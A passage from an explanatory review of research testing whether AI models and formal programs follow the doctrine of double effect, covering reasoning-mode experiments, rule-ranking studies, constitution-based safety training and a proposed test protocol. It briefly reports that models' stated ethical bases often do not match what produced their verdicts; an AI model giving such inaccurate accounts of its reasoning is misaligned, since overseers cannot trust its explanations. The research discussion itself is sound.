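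Turning reasoning on changed a model's verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and changed the ethical theory it named as its basis in 9% to 19%. A model's claim to be following double effect is therefore weak evidence that the doctrine produced its verdict, just as people's explanations were a poor guide to their verdicts in the Harvard survey. Madur wrote the scenarios himself without outside validation, and measured agreement between models rather than how verdicts change when a harm is a means to an end.

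Another approach is to tell a model which principles to follow. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten fairly small models 90 dilemmas, first without instructions and then with a ranked list of moral rules. Without instructions, nine of the ten prioritized avoiding direct harm over reducing total harm. All ten responded to the rankings, but several did not follow them consistently.

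A ban on direct harm differs from double effect. A doctor who withholds treatment to obtain a patient's organs does no direct physical harm but uses the patient's death as a means, which double effect forbids. Singh and colleagues also counted a refusal to answer as doing nothing, so a model that refused every question would appear to obey a rule against direct harm perfectly in Footbridge.

### A constitution that includes double effect

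Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained models to follow written lists of principles, called constitutions. There were four, each with ten articles. Article V of the "deontological agent" constitution is the doctrine of double effect. It forbids intending harm as a means or an end and allows that foreseen harm may be permissible, but it leaves out proportionality.

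The training worked roughly as follows:

1. Start with a small language model that has learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm.
2. Collect its answers to harmful requests, such as how to ruin a coworker's reputation.
3. Have a larger model criticize and rewrite the answers according to one of the constitutions.
4. Train the small model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

Del Pinal and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to measure how often the models gave unsafe answers. They also tested whether the models agreed with 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks.

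Before this training, more than 90% of the model's answers were unsafe. All four constitutions made the model much safer, even when the harmful requests in the training data came from just one category. With a broad range of requests, the deontological and consequentialist models were about equally safe, so the improvement does not depend on double effect. The deontological models also agreed with deontological statements much more than the consequentialist models did, and agreed least with utilitarian statements.

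Neither measure tests Article V. Nearly any ethical theory would advise against helping someone ruin a coworker's reputation, so a refusal does not show whether a model distinguishes means from side effects. Some of the statements also conflict with the doctrine. For example, the deontological agent is supposed to endorse the statement that it must follow moral rules without considering the consequences. Someone who accepts double effect should reject that statement, because proportionality requires weighing consequences.

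A direct test would give the trained models matched cases such as Loop and Man-in-front. To find out whether the doctrine made a difference, researchers would also have to train a version of the model without it. Deleting Article V would not be enough, because Article VII separately forbids using people merely as means.

### What a stronger test would contain

For a formal program, a stronger test could proceed as follows:

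1. The program's authors publish their rules and promise not to change them during the test.
2. Other people write new cases in matched pairs, varying the setting, the number of options and irrelevant details such as the victim's weight.
3. A separate group judges the cases, with human agents in some versions and robots in others.
4. Several people who know neither the wanted verdicts nor the doctrine translate each story into the program's language, working independently.
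5. The researchers compare the program's verdicts with people's judgments and with those of simple rivals, such as a ban on pushing.

The fourth step would measure how often the verdict depends on who encodes the case, which none of the trolley demonstrations measured. If a program forbids the push in Footbridge under only one person's encoding, that disagreement is a result, even if everyone described the story accurately.

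The new cases should include known difficulties, such as a painful injection that cures the patient, two bombings that are each enough to end a war, and a death that happens to create a job vacancy. The test should also use many cases, because a program that judged two randomly chosen cases correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it judged 20 out of 20 correctly, that upper limit would fall to about 14%.

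Realistic tasks would test the rest of the system. For example, Winfield and colleagues' robot sometimes turned from one rescue to the other and completed neither, a failure that a trolley case with a single decision could not have revealed.
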